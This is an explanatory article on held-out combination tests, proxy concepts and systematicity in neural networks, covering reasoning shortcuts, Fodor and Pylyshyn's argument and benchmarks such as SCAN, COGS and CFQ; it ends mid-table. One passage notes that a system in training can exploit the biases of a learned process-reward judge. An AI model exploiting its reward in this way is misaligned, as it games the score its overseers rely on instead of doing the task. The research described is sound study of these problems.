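# Whether held-out combination tests show that a learned system has the intended concepts

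## Concepts, proxies and held-out combinations

In a held-out combination test, researchers train a machine-learning system on some combinations of parts, such as colours and shapes, and then test it on combinations they left out. If the system handles these correctly, researchers often take this as a sign that it has learned the parts as separate concepts and can combine them freely. The tests matter because engineers seldom teach a system its concepts directly; they reward right answers, and the concepts are whatever the system ends up using to reach them.

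### Training by outcome

Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it, many times over, so that its outputs earn a better score. Under an *outcome reward* the score depends only on the final answer or action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function of the problem x and the answer y:

R_out(x, y) = 1 if a checker finds y correct, and 0 otherwise.

A reward is called sparse when a system receives one number for a whole attempt, even if it took hundreds of steps to reach y. Such a reward is reliable because a program can compare the answer with a known solution. A process reward instead adds up separate scores for the intermediate steps, which requires a judge. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, points out that this judge is itself a learned model, with biases that the system in training can exploit.

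The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on outcomes to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that works through mathematics and coding problems in writing. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward gave equal weight to whether the final answer was correct and whether the model put its reasoning between the proper tags. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. The method made the model's final answers more accurate, raising its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

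The effect of outcome rewards on the intermediate steps is less clear. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 40 reasoning tasks and cut its written reasoning short at successive points to see whether its answer would change. On 19 of the tasks, the answer depended less on the written reasoning after training than before, although accuracy generally rose. This is indirect evidence at best, because written reasoning is not a concept, but it is a case where the reward improved the answers without constraining how the model reached them.

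Two systems that give the same answer in every training case receive the same total reward, even if they work differently inside, so the reward cannot determine which of them training produces. The network's design, its random starting values and the order of the training examples can. The designers' intentions affect the result only where they have built them into one of these factors.

### The driving example

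*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simplified driving task, in which a car must choose between "stop" and "go" based on dashcam images. A neural network, the *concept extractor*, detects whether each image contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light. A hand-written *task rule* then maps these concept values to a decision, which is "stop" if there is a pedestrian or a red light and "go" otherwise. The designers know the right decision for each training image and score the car only on its decisions. They do not mark which images contain pedestrians, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

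Suppose the extractor swaps the two concepts, so that its "pedestrian" value switches on for red lights and its "red light" value for pedestrians.

| In the street | Extractor's "pedestrian" | Extractor's "red light" | Decision | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | off | off | go | right |
| Pedestrian only | off | on | stop | right |
| Red light only | on | off | stop | right |
| Both | on | on | stop | right |

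Swapping the two values never causes the car to be marked wrong, because the task rule gives the same result for "pedestrian or red light" as for "red light or pedestrian". The car would also never be marked wrong if the "red light" value switched on whenever either thing was present and the "pedestrian" value always stayed off. Marconato and colleagues call errors of this kind *reasoning shortcuts*.

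(Strictly, their car learns from labels, which give the correct decision, and not from a reward, which only grades the decision it made. With two options the difference vanishes, since a wrong mark for "stop" means that "go" was right.)

Such a car is fine if all anyone wants is for it to stop and go at the right moments, as Marconato and colleagues openly acknowledge. Problems arise when someone relies on its concepts. An engineer who asks why the car braked for a child will read that there was a red light, and one who reuses the extractor under a rule that treats people and traffic lights differently may get dangerous driving decisions.

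### Intended concepts and proxies

The *intended concept* is the distinction in the world that the designers want the system to track, such as "a pedestrian is present". A *proxy concept* is a different distinction that also gives the right outcomes in training, such as "a pedestrian or a red light is present".

Proxies also appear in far simpler settings than driving. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures. One uses shape, another uses location, and a third uses the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network used location, and its performance fell to chance when the researchers moved the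 stars and moons around.

Nothing in the pictures makes shape the right rule and location the wrong one, although most people would say the exercise was about shape. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". The intended concept depends on what the designers want, and the training data may fit several proxies as perfectly as they fit that concept.

### Familiar cases and new combinations

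The usual check on a trained system is its *in-distribution accuracy*, the share of correct outputs on new cases drawn in the same way as the training cases. Engineers set aside a random portion of their data and measure accuracy on it. This check detects memorisation of individual examples, but it is little help in detecting reliance on a proxy, because whatever made the proxy work in training is also present in the set-aside data. A system using the location rule would still do well on new star pictures with the stars in the usual corners.

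D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how wide this gap can be in practice. They retrained systems for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing with changes as trivial as a new random starting point. In-distribution accuracy stayed the same, but behaviour on specially designed tests varied between copies. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different systems with near-equal accuracy, so that the one it does return is more or less arbitrary. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that lead to different predictions elsewhere. The swapped car would not count under that definition, because it makes the same decisions as the intended car in every street scene and differs only in its concepts.

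In a held-out combination test, researchers deliberately separate training cases from test cases using a rule called a *split*. *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020) used a small split to test whether a question-answering program could name the shape of an object of a given colour. The program's training included a blue car and a green table but never a blue table, so only the pairing was new. The program did well above chance on the withheld pairs, though somewhat worse than on those it had trained on.

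A single set of images can be used to measure both kinds of accuracy. *Complexity Induction* (2026) uses three shapes in four colours, which makes twelve combinations, and withholds two, for instance the red circle and the yellow triangle. It splits the images of the other ten combinations into 80% for training and 20% for checking. Accuracy on the 20% is in-distribution accuracy, and accuracy on the two withheld combinations is the result of the held-out combination test.

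A held-out test measures combination only if every part in it occurred in training. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) states this condition formally. Each case is described by its parts z₁, …, z_K (here, a colour and a shape), and each z_k must take exactly the same values in the test as in training, however different the combinations are. If no training image contained purple, a purple triangle would break the condition, and a failure on it would not be evidence about recombination. Occurrence in training is only weak evidence that the system knows a part, so testers also take high training accuracy as evidence that the parts are familiar, as *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) explains.

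The result of a held-out combination test depends on the training set as much as on the system. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators on four shapes in eight colours. The generators got 38.4% of the withheld combinations right when a quarter of all combinations were in the training set, and 100% when three quarters were. The number of training images was about the same throughout. A failed test may therefore mean only that each part appeared in too few combinations during training.

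### Structure and content

A passed test might show that the system recombines its parts (*structure*), and it might also show that those parts mean what the designers intended (*content*). The two are easy to confuse when discussing these tests, because a person who has one usually has the other.

The standard definitions describe structure. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) gives the example that someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". The cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who brought this property into the debate over neural networks in 1988, contrasted it with looking up whole sentences in a memorised list. *Toward Compositional Behavior*, a survey of researchers' views, gives a working definition based only on outputs, in which a model that gives correct outputs for the parts of an input also gives a correct output for the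 whole. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) adds that this definition leaves out what the model saw in training, so a model could meet it by remembering wholes it has already seen. *Behavioural systematicity* means handling new arrangements of familiar parts correctly. *Representational systematicity* is a stronger property, which requires the system's internal states to be built from reusable parts, so that a system able to represent one arrangement can represent the others.

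A learner can misunderstand a concept and still combine it fluently with others. If every brown animal a child has met had short hair, she might think "brown" means short-haired, yet still combine the word with "cat", "horse" or "rabbit" as easily as anyone. A system can also make accurate classifications without concepts it can recombine. For example, it might have one accurate detector for blue cars and another for green tables, but no concept of blue that it could apply to a table.

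In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used images illustrating 18 invented words, each standing for one combination of layout, shape and edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of smooth ovals. To test whether the networks relied on these features, the researchers changed only one feature of an image and checked whether the network changed its word accordingly. The networks were right about 98% of the time. But when 99% of the training images for each word shared a colour, even networks pretrained on other images fell to about 75% on images that broke the link between word and colour. That is still far above the 5.6% expected from guessing, so colour had only partly replaced the intended features.

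To test structure, Lovering and Pavlick trained simple detectors to read a feature such as "vertical" from the network's internal state, then tested them on words left out of the detectors' training. The detectors worked fairly well, at around 75% when they had learned the feature in a single setting and better when they had learned it in many. When the feature was erased from the internal state, the detectors could no longer find it, but the networks still chose words as if it were there. Lovering and Pavlick leave open whether the networks were using some other record of the feature or the erasing method was too crude. They also mention that their test of content has a loophole because it looks only at outputs. A model could respond correctly to the world without its internal concepts being tied to the world in the right way, as happens with the swapped car.

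### Certifying a concept

When people say that a test "shows" a system has a concept, they can mean claims of very different strength. The training and test results E together *certify* the intended concept h* if h* is the only concept in a stated class of candidates H that fits them.

In the stars and moons example, the candidate rules were shape, location and pixel count. New pictures of the original kind rule out none of these. Suppose a network also passes a test with figures of random size, which rules out pixel count, and another with figures in random places, which rules out location. Only shape remains, so the tests have certified it relative to this class of candidates. But a rule that counts sharp points would also pass both tests, because a star has more of them than a crescent moon. If the class includes that rule, the same results no longer certify shape.

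Raising one's confidence is easier. Give each of the four rules a probability of one quarter at the start. After the two tests, shape and point-counting remain, at one half each. Confidence in shape has doubled and the tests have certified nothing. Nor will more tests of the same sort help, because for two candidates h and h′ that predict the same results,

P(h | E) / P(h′ | E) = P(h) / P(h′).

The evidence does not change the odds between the two hypotheses. Any preference for one must come from something else, such as a belief that networks of this design tend to find the simpler rule.

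Wiedemer and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that a model which fits its training images will also be right on every new combination. Among other things, the training images must be varied enough, and the model must combine parts in the same way as the process that made the images. They tested this on images of two small figures, measuring fit with R² (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). A model built to combine parts in the right way scored 0.957 on images like those in training and 0.951 over all combinations, while a model without this structure scored 0.948 and −0.500. However, both models received the true position, shape, size and colour of each figure as input. The theorem covers how a model combines parts and assumes that the description of each part is given.

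A car trained only on "stop" and "go" labels must learn its concepts from the images, and it is corrected only on its final decision. Suppose such a system passes a held-out combination test, and we accept that it can recombine its parts. Does the pass rule out the proxies that also fit its training data? If it rules out some of them, which ones, and does that depend on the task rule or on the combinations the testers withheld? If a proxy survives, does the pass make it less likely relative to the intended concept, or leave the odds unchanged?

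## Systematicity as a claim about minds

In their survey of the field, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) observe that many researchers present their held-out combination tests as answers to a challenge from cognitive science. Fodor and Pylyshyn posed that challenge in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued that the ability to think one thought always comes with the ability to think certain others, and that the neural networks popular at the time could not explain why. Their argument was about human and animal minds and did not involve held-out tests.

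### The argument of 1988

Classical theories of the mind treat thinking as operations on symbols, which combine into larger symbols much as words combine into sentences. Connectionist theories treat it as activity spreading through a network of simple units, whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience.

Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that can infer A from "A and B". Whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on the classical machine's tape, the machine writes P. The expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the same rule works on "C and D" or any other pair. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" and a connection that passes activity from it to a node labelled "A". The first node has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label, and changing the labels would not affect how the machine runs. Spreading the node over many units does not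 give it such parts, because the individual units do not stand for A or B.

The argument starts from the observation that nobody knows how to say in English that John loves the girl without also knowing how to say that the girl loves John. More generally, whoever understands aRb understands bRa, where a and b are things and R is a relation between them. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, the same must hold of thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals. They say it would be strange to find a creature that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They admit that this is an empirical bet and allow for exceptions, such as an animal that reacts to the shape of a predator as an undivided whole.

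Fodor and Pylyshyn also claim that the pattern is no accident. Someone who learns a language from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers never have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind with such gaps "punctate" and hold that a good theory should explain why no such minds exist.

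Structured symbols would explain systematicity. Suppose English has a rule that a noun phrase, a verb such as "loves" and another noun phrase make a sentence. Anyone who knows this rule and counts "John" and "the girl" as noun phrases can form four sentences with "loves", including "the girl loves John" and "John loves John". If thoughts are built from reusable mental symbols in the same way, anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

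A network of nodes without parts doesn't guarantee this. It may have a node for John loving the girl but none for the girl loving John. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that such a network could just as easily model a mind that draws simple inferences from premises with one, three or five parts, but not from those with two, four or six. A connectionist could reply that all real brains happen to have both nodes or neither. Something must then keep brains that way, and Fodor and Pylyshyn say that structured symbols are the only known mechanism that could. They conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where its states represent the world. They accept that neurons might form a network that *implements* a symbol system, the way circuits run a program.

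### Four sentences on a list

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, use a thought experiment to distinguish behaving systematically from explaining systematicity. They imagine a group of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to store this language is probably to list the sentences, each as a single unit. A mind with the full list would use every sentence correctly and so pass any test of its behaviour within the language.

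The list does not explain why every mind in the group has all four sentences. A mind that stores each sentence separately could have any of sixteen sets, from no sentences to all four, so it would be a coincidence if every mind had the complete set. But if each mind has two terms, one relation and a rule that any term may stand on either side of the relation, then it must have all four sentences.

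Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that these minds might store a list, which may well be the most efficient method for so small a language. They claim only that a theory needs some level of description at which the set's completeness follows from something else. So on their reading, a network that behaves systematically does not answer the 1988 challenge. Fodor and Pylyshyn already accepted that a network could implement a symbol system, and such a network would behave systematically.

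A held-out combination test brings in how the minds acquired their sentences, which the thought experiment leaves out. A learner that only lists the sentences it meets would have no entry for bRb if its training contained only the other three, and its failure on bRb would reveal this. Passing would show that the learner had done more than copy its training examples, but one pass would not explain why training led to a complete set or show whether it would do so again.

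### Binding with tensor products

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected to the claim that networks lack structured representations. They pointed out that connectionists had made numerous attempts to represent structure, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The most developed attempt came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who says in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) that his work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

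A network that simply adds its representations of John and the girl does not record who loves whom. If John is the pair of numbers (1, 2) and the girl is (4, 1), the sum is (5, 3) whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John. The network could instead have one symbol for John-as-lover and another for John-as-loved, a proposal that Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute to Geoffrey Hinton. They object that if the two symbols have no parts in common, a mind could have one without the other, and so could be able to think that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John.

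Smolensky gives each role its own vector (a list of numbers) and multiplies it by the vector for whoever fills the role, using the *tensor product*. The tensor product v ⊗ w is the grid of products vᵢwⱼ, one for each pairing of an element of v with an element of w. For example, let "lover" be (1, 1) and "loved" be (1, −1). The table shows each grid row by row, with semicolons between rows, and omits the verb, which would have its own role.

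| Thought | Lover's grid | Loved one's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | (1, 1; 2, 2) | (4, −4; 1, −1) | (5, −3; 3, 1) |
| The girl loves John | (4, 4; 1, 1) | (1, −1; 2, −2) | (5, 3; 3, −1) |

The sums differ, so the network can tell the two thoughts apart. It can also recover the parts. To find the lover in the first thought, multiply each row of the sum by the "lover" vector, element by element, add up the results and divide by 2:

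(5×1 − 3×1)/2 = 1 and (3×1 + 1×1)/2 = 2.

The answer is (1, 2), the vector for John. The same calculation on the second thought gives (4, 1), the vector for the girl. Recovery is exact here because the two role vectors are at right angles, and Smolensky shows that it can remain exact for larger structures until they exceed the network's capacity. Both thoughts use the same vectors for John, the girl and the two roles, so a network that can form one thought has everything needed to form the other.

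In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991, first published 1990) argued in reply that the network only implements a symbol system if its vectors have parts in the classical sense, and does not explain systematicity if they lack them. A part in the classical sense must be present whenever the whole is, just as anyone who writes "John loves the girl" also writes "John". In the example above, the whole thought is the four numbers 5, −3, 3 and 1, which do not include John's pattern (1, 2). A calculation can recover the pattern, but on this view a part cannot cause anything unless it is actually present.

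This exchange was never settled. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, disputes the definition of "part" on which the reply depends. Guarini, in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends the view that tensor products account for systematicity without implementing a classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that the 1988 argument fails but that its conclusion survives the supposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's. *On being systematically connectionist*, written several years into the dispute, says that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that anyone had met the challenge. Fodor (1997) did not concede it either, and the subtitle of his *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* says that Smolensky's solution "still" doesn't work.

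The more pressing problem for a system that learns is that it need not use tensor products at all. Smolensky designed his representations by hand. McCoy (2025) hypothesizes that ordinary networks learn similar ones without being designed to, and tests this by measuring how closely tensor products can be fitted to a network's internal states. A good match would be evidence that the network has reusable parts, but it would not show that training had to produce them.

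### Whether symbols explain it either

Fodor and McLaughlin wanted systematicity to follow from a mind's architecture as a matter of law, so that any mind with the right architecture would have to be systematic. The cognitive scientist Hadley answered that, in a sense, neither classical nor connectionist architectures meet this standard. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued similarly that a symbol system may be able to represent aRb but not bRa, so classical theorists also need an extra assumption to rule out such gaps, though they had criticised connectionists for needing one.

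Such a system is easy to construct. Goodale and Mascarenhas take the relation "x introduced y to z" and three terms, for Ann, Bill and Claire. The ordinary rule lets any term fill any position, but a restricted rule allows only Ann in the first position and only Bill and Claire in the other two. A mind with the restricted rule can think that Ann introduced Bill to Claire but not that Bill introduced Ann to Claire, even though its thoughts have parts and it reuses them.

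Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the restricted rule is more complicated and would need a special reason, so symbol systems are systematic "by default", although people can contrive exceptions. They add that this answer did not satisfy everyone, and that Phillips and Wilson (2014) used category theory, a branch of mathematics, to identify the symbol systems that must be systematic.

The appeal to defaults gives the classical side an advantage, since a symbol system needs extra work to produce a gap and a collection of separate nodes does not. But the advantage is smaller than the original argument suggested, because a mind won't necessarily have the rule that is shorter to write down. To conclude that it does, a classical theorist has to add an assumption about evolution or learning, such as that learners tend to settle on simple rules. Connectionists can make the same sort of assumption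 about networks.

### Doubts about the starting point

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought no one could plausibly deny that language is in fact systematic, but some people have. The philosopher Kent Johnson, for example, argued in 2004 that natural language is not systematic in the sense the argument needs.

It is unclear whether everyone who understands "the girl drinks milk" also understands "milk drinks the girl". One might say they do, because they know what would have to happen for it to be true and that it never does. Or one might say they recognise the grammar but fail to form any thought. The answer depends on what counts as understanding, which the original argument leaves fairly vague. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves make an exception for idioms, since knowing what "the man kicked the bucket" means doesn't help someone understand "the man kicked over the bucket". They also say it is uncertain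 exactly how systematic natural languages are.

*Systematicity redux* (2009) defends the original claim by defining systematicity more carefully, and notes that some critics had claimed not to understand the notion at all. Doubts about human systematicity matter for machine learning because people are supposed to set the standard. If people are systematic only within limits, then a network that fails on some odd combinations may not differ from them in kind. People also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to their abilities. In Goodale and Mascarenhas's example, someone reacts differently to a sentence about Bill because of a bad experience with a person of that name.

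### From minds to learners

The 1988 claim is about how the abilities a mind has at one time are related, regardless of how it acquired them. In 1994, Hadley restated it as a claim about learners, asking which new sentences a system can handle given the sentences it learned from. Vegner and colleagues set out his three levels of systematicity, which the sentences below illustrate in simple form.

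| Level | In training | In the test | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | "Mary loves Jim", "Jim loves John" | "Mary loves John" | The combination. Each word keeps a position it had in training. |
| Quasi | "Mary loves John", "Tom knows Jim loves Mary" | "Tom knows Mary loves John" | The combination inside an embedded clause. Each word in the clause had the same position in a simple sentence. |
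| Strong | "Mary loves John", "Jim loves Mary" | "John loves Mary" | The position. "John" was never a subject in training. |

A system is strongly systematic only if it can also handle words in new positions inside embedded clauses. Hadley considered this level the closest to what people can do.

The levels make a claim about minds testable, because each one specifies what the training set must contain and leave out. They also show how much a test leaves untested. A program that learns from blue cars and green tables and then names the shape of a blue table, as in the earlier example, shows weak systematicity at most. According to Vegner and colleagues, image tests of this type cannot show anything stronger, partly because colour plays the same role throughout. For instance, it always fills the inside of a shape and never its outline.

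Hadley applied his standard to five well-known connectionist models, including Smolensky's. Phillips, in *Are feedforward and recurrent networks systematic?*, reports that Hadley found none of them strongly systematic, because every word had probably appeared during training in every position it could take. Their success on new sentences was therefore no evidence that they could use a word in a new position.

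Phillips then showed why that step is hard for some networks. He considered a network that receives an ordered pair, such as (John, Mary), and must reproduce it. The network has a separate output unit for each name in each position. If Mary never comes second in training, the correct value for the unit "Mary, second" is always "off", so training provides no information about when that unit should switch on, even with more examples of the same kind.

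Phillips then tried a recurrent network, which receives the names one at a time through the same units. In training, all five names appeared in first position, but only four appeared in second. With 200 training examples, the network reproduced the remaining name in second position without error in all five runs. With 50 examples, it was right 76% of the time if the most active unit counted as its answer, and 36% if every unit had to be close to its target. Only 20 different pairs were possible in training, so most of the extra examples must have been repeats. He still concludes that neither network is systematic. Reproducing a pair was only one of his two tasks; the other was answering questions about its members.

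Even a pass at the strong level can have a simple explanation. In one model that seemed to pass, the logical symbols p, q and r all shared a numerical feature, and the new symbol s consisted of that feature alone. Phillips points out that the network had already learned to respond to this feature, so s was not really new to it.

### Behaviour and representation

Hadley's levels concern behavioural systematicity, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were arguing about representational systematicity. Vegner and colleagues compare the relation between the two to the relation between recall and memory in psychology. Psychologists cannot observe memory, so they measure how many items people recall from a list, which is evidence about memory only to the extent that recall depends on it.

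Animal research offers a cautionary example. In one task, an animal sees two red shapes, then chooses between two blue shapes and a pair with one red and one blue. Choosing the blue pair seems to require the concept of sameness, and researchers took success as a sign that an animal had it. Later work by Joël Fagot, Michael Young and Edward Wasserman, which Vegner and colleagues describe, showed that some animals were responding only to how much the items in a set varied.

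In one of three cases that Vegner and colleagues distinguish, a system behaves systematically on a test that it could have passed in some other way. Neither passing nor failing such a test is evidence about the system's representations. They note, for example, that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN, a widely used test built from artificial commands.

In another case, a system behaves systematically on a test that really requires systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues consider the behavior good evidence of such representations for anyone who accepts Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory, but think that proof would require examining the system's internal states. Finding a system that behaved this way without systematic representations would overcome the 1988 challenge.

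In the remaining case, a system fails a test that requires systematicity. It may lack the right representations, or it may have them and not use them, like a child who knows where a hidden toy is but is too distracted to reach for it. Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), whom Vegner and colleagues cite, trained a network on a task that required recombining hidden variables. The researchers could read these variables off the network's internal activity, but the network did not use them on unfamiliar combinations, and it failed.

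These cases are harder to separate in practice than in theory, because a system can get the same high score with or without reusable parts. To know that a test requires systematicity, testers would have to rule out every other way of passing it, which Vegner and colleagues acknowledge is hard.

### Which concepts the parts express

Even if someone showed that a system has reusable internal parts and uses them, that would not show what the parts stand for. Fodor and Pylyshyn say that systematicity is a property of a language's syntax, not its vocabulary. They consider the phrase book a good model for vocabulary, because people learn words more or less one at a time. A person may know what "cat" refers to and have no idea what "deciduous conifer" refers to.

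They do place one condition on meaning, the principle of compositionality, which requires a word to contribute roughly the same meaning to every expression it appears in. Their example is the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris, because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This works only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. If it meant "furrier than" in one of the premises, the conclusion would not follow.

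The condition excludes a symbol whose meaning shifts from one combination to the next, but not one that has the same wrong meaning throughout, like the word "brown" for the child who thinks it means short-haired. The inference would still be valid if a thinker's symbol for "slower than" stood for "cheaper than" in every thought, because "cheaper than" is also transitive.

A wrong assignment sometimes leaves the available thoughts unchanged. In the language of four sentences, let R stand for loving, a for John and b for the girl. If the meanings of a and b are exchanged, aRb changes from meaning that John loves the girl to meaning that the girl loves John, and bRa changes the other way. Together, the four sentences still express the same four thoughts. Similarly, the driving system that swaps pedestrians and red lights has a distinct internal state for neither, for each alone and for both.

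Fodor and Pylyshyn did not need to deal with such cases. Both sides in their dispute assumed that mental states represent things in the world, and disagreed about how those states are put together.

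## How held-out tests are built and how they mislead

Thirty years after Fodor and Pylyshyn's paper, Lake and Baroni (2018) turned its challenge into a practical test in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They trained networks on commands such as "walk", "walk twice" and "jump", then checked whether the networks could carry out "jump twice". Other researchers have since built many similar tests with questions, sentences and pictures instead of commands. In all of them, every part of a test item also appears in training, but the tests differ in what counts as a part and in how far the test combinations are from the training ones.

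### SCAN

Lake and Baroni's test, SCAN, pairs each of 20,910 commands in a simplified English of 13 words with one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of a recurrent network, which reads a command word by word and then writes the actions one at a time.

In the random split, the networks trained on 80% of the commands and were tested on the rest. The best network got 99.8% right, and one that trained on only 4% of the commands still reached about 93%. The task was fairly easy, though, because the networks mostly had to join two familiar phrases. Each command is either a single phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after". Even when the training set held just 2% of the commands, it included every phrase from the test commands, eight times on average. Vegner and colleagues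 suspect that this split demands only weak systematicity, the lowest of Hadley's levels.

In the length split, the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48. Vegner and colleagues think this split requires at least quasi-systematicity. The best network scored 20.8%. Preventing it from ending its answers too early raised its score to 60.2%, so many of its errors came from stopping too early.

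The withheld-word split comes closest to the 1988 argument. The training set contained "jump" only on its own, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in every construction. The best network got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. This split is meant to test strong systematicity, because the network has to handle "jump" in positions where it never appeared in training. However, the commands contain no embedded clauses.

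However, when Lake and Baroni withheld "turn left" in the same way, the best network scored 90.3%. This test was probably easier than the "jump" test because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and many other commands, which gave the network practice in producing it in the middle of a sequence. JUMP had only ever been a complete answer. Phillips had found a similar problem in much simpler networks.

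Even with "turn left", where the network mostly succeeded, its errors were odd. In a typical run, it handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command. A person who understood the longer command would almost certainly understand the shorter one, so the network had probably not learned the rule a person would use.

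Performance on "jump" improved when the training set included some longer commands containing the word. With eight of these commands, the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network acquired these abilities bit by bit, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn expected a mind with the right structure to have all of them at once.

### PCFG SET and COGS

*Compositionality decomposed* introduced PCFG SET, a test that uses operations on strings of letters. One input is "echo append C , prepend B , A". The innermost operation comes first, so "prepend B , A" gives A B. Appending that to C gives C A B, and "echo" repeats the last letter, so the answer is C A B B.

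*Compositionality decomposed* gives results for three architectures, including a recurrent network and a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models.

| PCFG SET test | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 79% | 92% |
| Four pairs of operations withheld | 53% | 72% |
| Nine or more operations, after training on up to eight | 30% | 50% |

The test with withheld pairs requires at most quasi-systematicity by Hadley's definitions, because each operation still appears in training in other pairs. The test with longer inputs requires at least quasi-systematicity, for the same reason that SCAN's length split does.

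Withholding just four pairs lowered accuracy by at least 20 percentage points compared with the random split. This drop is surprising because most inputs in the random split were already new combinations of operations and letters, and the designers had built the data so that only a network that recombined the parts should do well.

They also tried tests that do not depend on withholding combinations. In one, they gave a few pairs of operations a new meaning in the training data that broke the general rule, and tracked how the networks handled those pairs during training. When such exceptions were rare enough, all three architectures at first applied the general rule to them. This is fairly good evidence that the networks had learned the rule, because copying the training examples would have produced the new meaning.

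In another test, the researchers replaced the inner part of an input with its result, for example "prepend B , A" with "A B". A network that worked from the inside out should give the same final answer either way, but the networks did so only 46% to 59% of the time. This result is harder to interpret because many of the mistakes came on strings of more than five letters, which never appeared in the training inputs. The test may therefore not have met the requirement that its parts be familiar.

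In COGS, by Kim and Linzen (2020), the network must translate ordinary English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what. For "Mila liked that the cake was offered to Emma", part of the answer is "offer . recipient ( x _ 6 , Emma )", which means that Emma is the recipient in the event described by word 6, "offered" (counting from zero). Some test sentences require strong systematicity because they put a noun in a grammatical role it never had in training. For example, a noun that appeared only as a subject in training may appear as an object in the test.

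In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) tested newer systems on both SCAN and COGS. Two of these systems, BART and T5, are *pretrained*, meaning they had been trained on a large body of text before they were given either benchmark. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

| Test | Recurrent network | Transformer | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
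| SCAN, random split | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 94.9 |
| SCAN, "turn left" withheld | 61.1 | 64.8 | 63.1 | 70.3 |
| SCAN, "jump" withheld | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 95.0 |
| COGS, random split | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| COGS, new combinations | 21.3 | 56.1 | 78.6 | 82.9 |

T5 got almost everything right on SCAN's "jump" split, where the best network had scored 1.2% five years earlier, but it scored only 14.1% on the length split. Sun and colleagues note that some specialised architectures do well on SCAN, and excluded them from the comparison as too narrow.

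### Measuring how new a combination is

SCAN's designers chose by hand which word or length to withhold. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues wanted a less arbitrary method, so in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) they built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, companies and people. The network must translate each question into a database query. For example, "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name, becomes a query that counts the records listing M0 as a film writer.

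A set of 443 rules generates the questions and queries. Keysers and colleagues call the individual rules *atoms* and the ways in which they combine *compounds*. A good split should have every test atom in training, at about the same frequency, while the compounds should be as different as possible. To measure this, they compare the frequencies p_k in training with the frequencies q_k in the test:

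C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α).

C is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. The two divergences are

D_A = 1 − C_0.5, calculated on the atoms, and
D_C = 1 − C_0.1, calculated on the compounds.

With an α of 0.1, compound divergence depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it does. So a split can't achieve a high divergence just by making the test compounds rare in training.

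Consider a toy split with coloured shapes, in which colours and shapes are the atoms and whole pictures are the compounds.

| | Red circle | Blue square | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
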